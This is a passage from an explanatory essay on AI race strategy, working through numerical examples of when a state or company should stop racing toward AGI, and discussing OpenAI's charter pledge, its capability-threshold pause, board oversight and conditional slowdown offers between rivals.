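A government can decide before it starts racing what would make it stop. In the example, a state that has already spent the 20 should stop for an offer with q = 0.6 only if p is below 0.26, because carrying on is then worth 160p − 60. This threshold is lower than the 0.39 needed to start, so a state with a 30% chance of winning shouldn't enter the race but should finish it if the 20 is already spent.

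Past spending can be a good reason to continue a programme, because the money left to spend buys more. But it can also keep a programme alive for bad reasons, since by the time the evidence arrives, officials have staked their reputations on the programme and companies and regions depend on its contracts. The American missile build-up after 1961 showed that better information doesn't necessarily stop a programme with strong support.

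A state is more likely to write an honest rule if it does so early, before these interests form. The rule needs indicators that officials can check. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of reaching a milestone within a year if the state is ahead and a 20% chance if it is behind. If the project misses the milestone, the chance that the state is ahead falls from 50% to 20%, and p falls to 0.22. Carrying on is then worth −24.8. The state should stop if q is still 0.6, but if q has fallen to 0.5, an offer is worth −25, almost the same as carrying on. The rule should therefore cover the rival's willingness to agree as well as the state's own progress.

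OpenAI wrote one of the best-known rules of this kind into its charter in 2018. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Before stepping aside for a rival, OpenAI would have to judge the rival's values and odds of success, which are very hard to measure from outside. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the company's restructuring, was still asking OpenAI to confirm its promise to step aside and explain how it would work. The *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (California Attorney General, 2025) requires the company to publish the charter. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by its chief executive, leaves out the promise, according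 to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

A rule based on a company's own technology is easier to apply. OpenAI also has a framework under which it should stop development if a model reaches a "critical" level of capability. When its Astra model approached that level in hacking, the company paused some training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August 2026. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised the safeguards for such a model instead of setting them out in an updated framework. The threshold caused a pause, but OpenAI hadn't settled the conditions for resuming in advance.

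Somebody must also be willing to enforce the rule. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt releases, but 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* warns that it may lack the will. The committee's chair testified that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. Those requests are only weak evidence that the committee would abandon a race, which is much harder than delaying a product.

A public stopping rule has another drawback, which is that it helps the rival. In the patent-race models, a leader holds on because it expects the follower to quit. If a state announces when it will give up, its rival learns how long to hold on and what to fake to make it quit. The state may do better to keep the rule secret, but then the public can't hold the government to it.

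Fudenberg and Koh describe a rule that avoids this problem because it doesn't require the leader to give up. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A leader could follow this rule without knowing exactly where its rival stands, but it would need a good measure of safety. People who want to continue would have a strong incentive to dispute that measure.

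### Making a conditional offer early

The offer in the example is a desperate one, since the state loses if the rival refuses. A better offer is conditional: the state will slow down if the rival does, and will race otherwise. Suppose a refusal costs the state some time, which lowers p from 0.4 to 0.3. Racing after a refusal is then worth −32. With q = 0.6, the conditional offer is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−32) = −6.8

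This beats both racing at once (−16) and the desperate offer (−18), and the state doesn't need to know whether it is ahead. But if the state waits until the race has alarmed the rival and q is 0.2, the same offer is worth −23.6, which is worse than racing. At these odds, the offer is worth making only if q is above 0.38.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect a high q early on. They think a state that holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race, and that racing is in a state's interest only if its rival races too. In July 2025 they argued that the United States and China weren't yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries.

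The rival might accept and then keep racing in secret. If a false acceptance leads to defeat, the conditional offer is still better than racing as long as fewer than about 22% of acceptances are false. A state that can't inspect its rival's laboratories would struggle to be that confident. The rival may also not believe the offer, because a state that intends to race has a reason to make the same one to try to slow its rival down.

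Offers can also meet resistance at home. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to pace the most advanced development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a company that is ahead may gain from a slowdown even if it does not fear a disaster.
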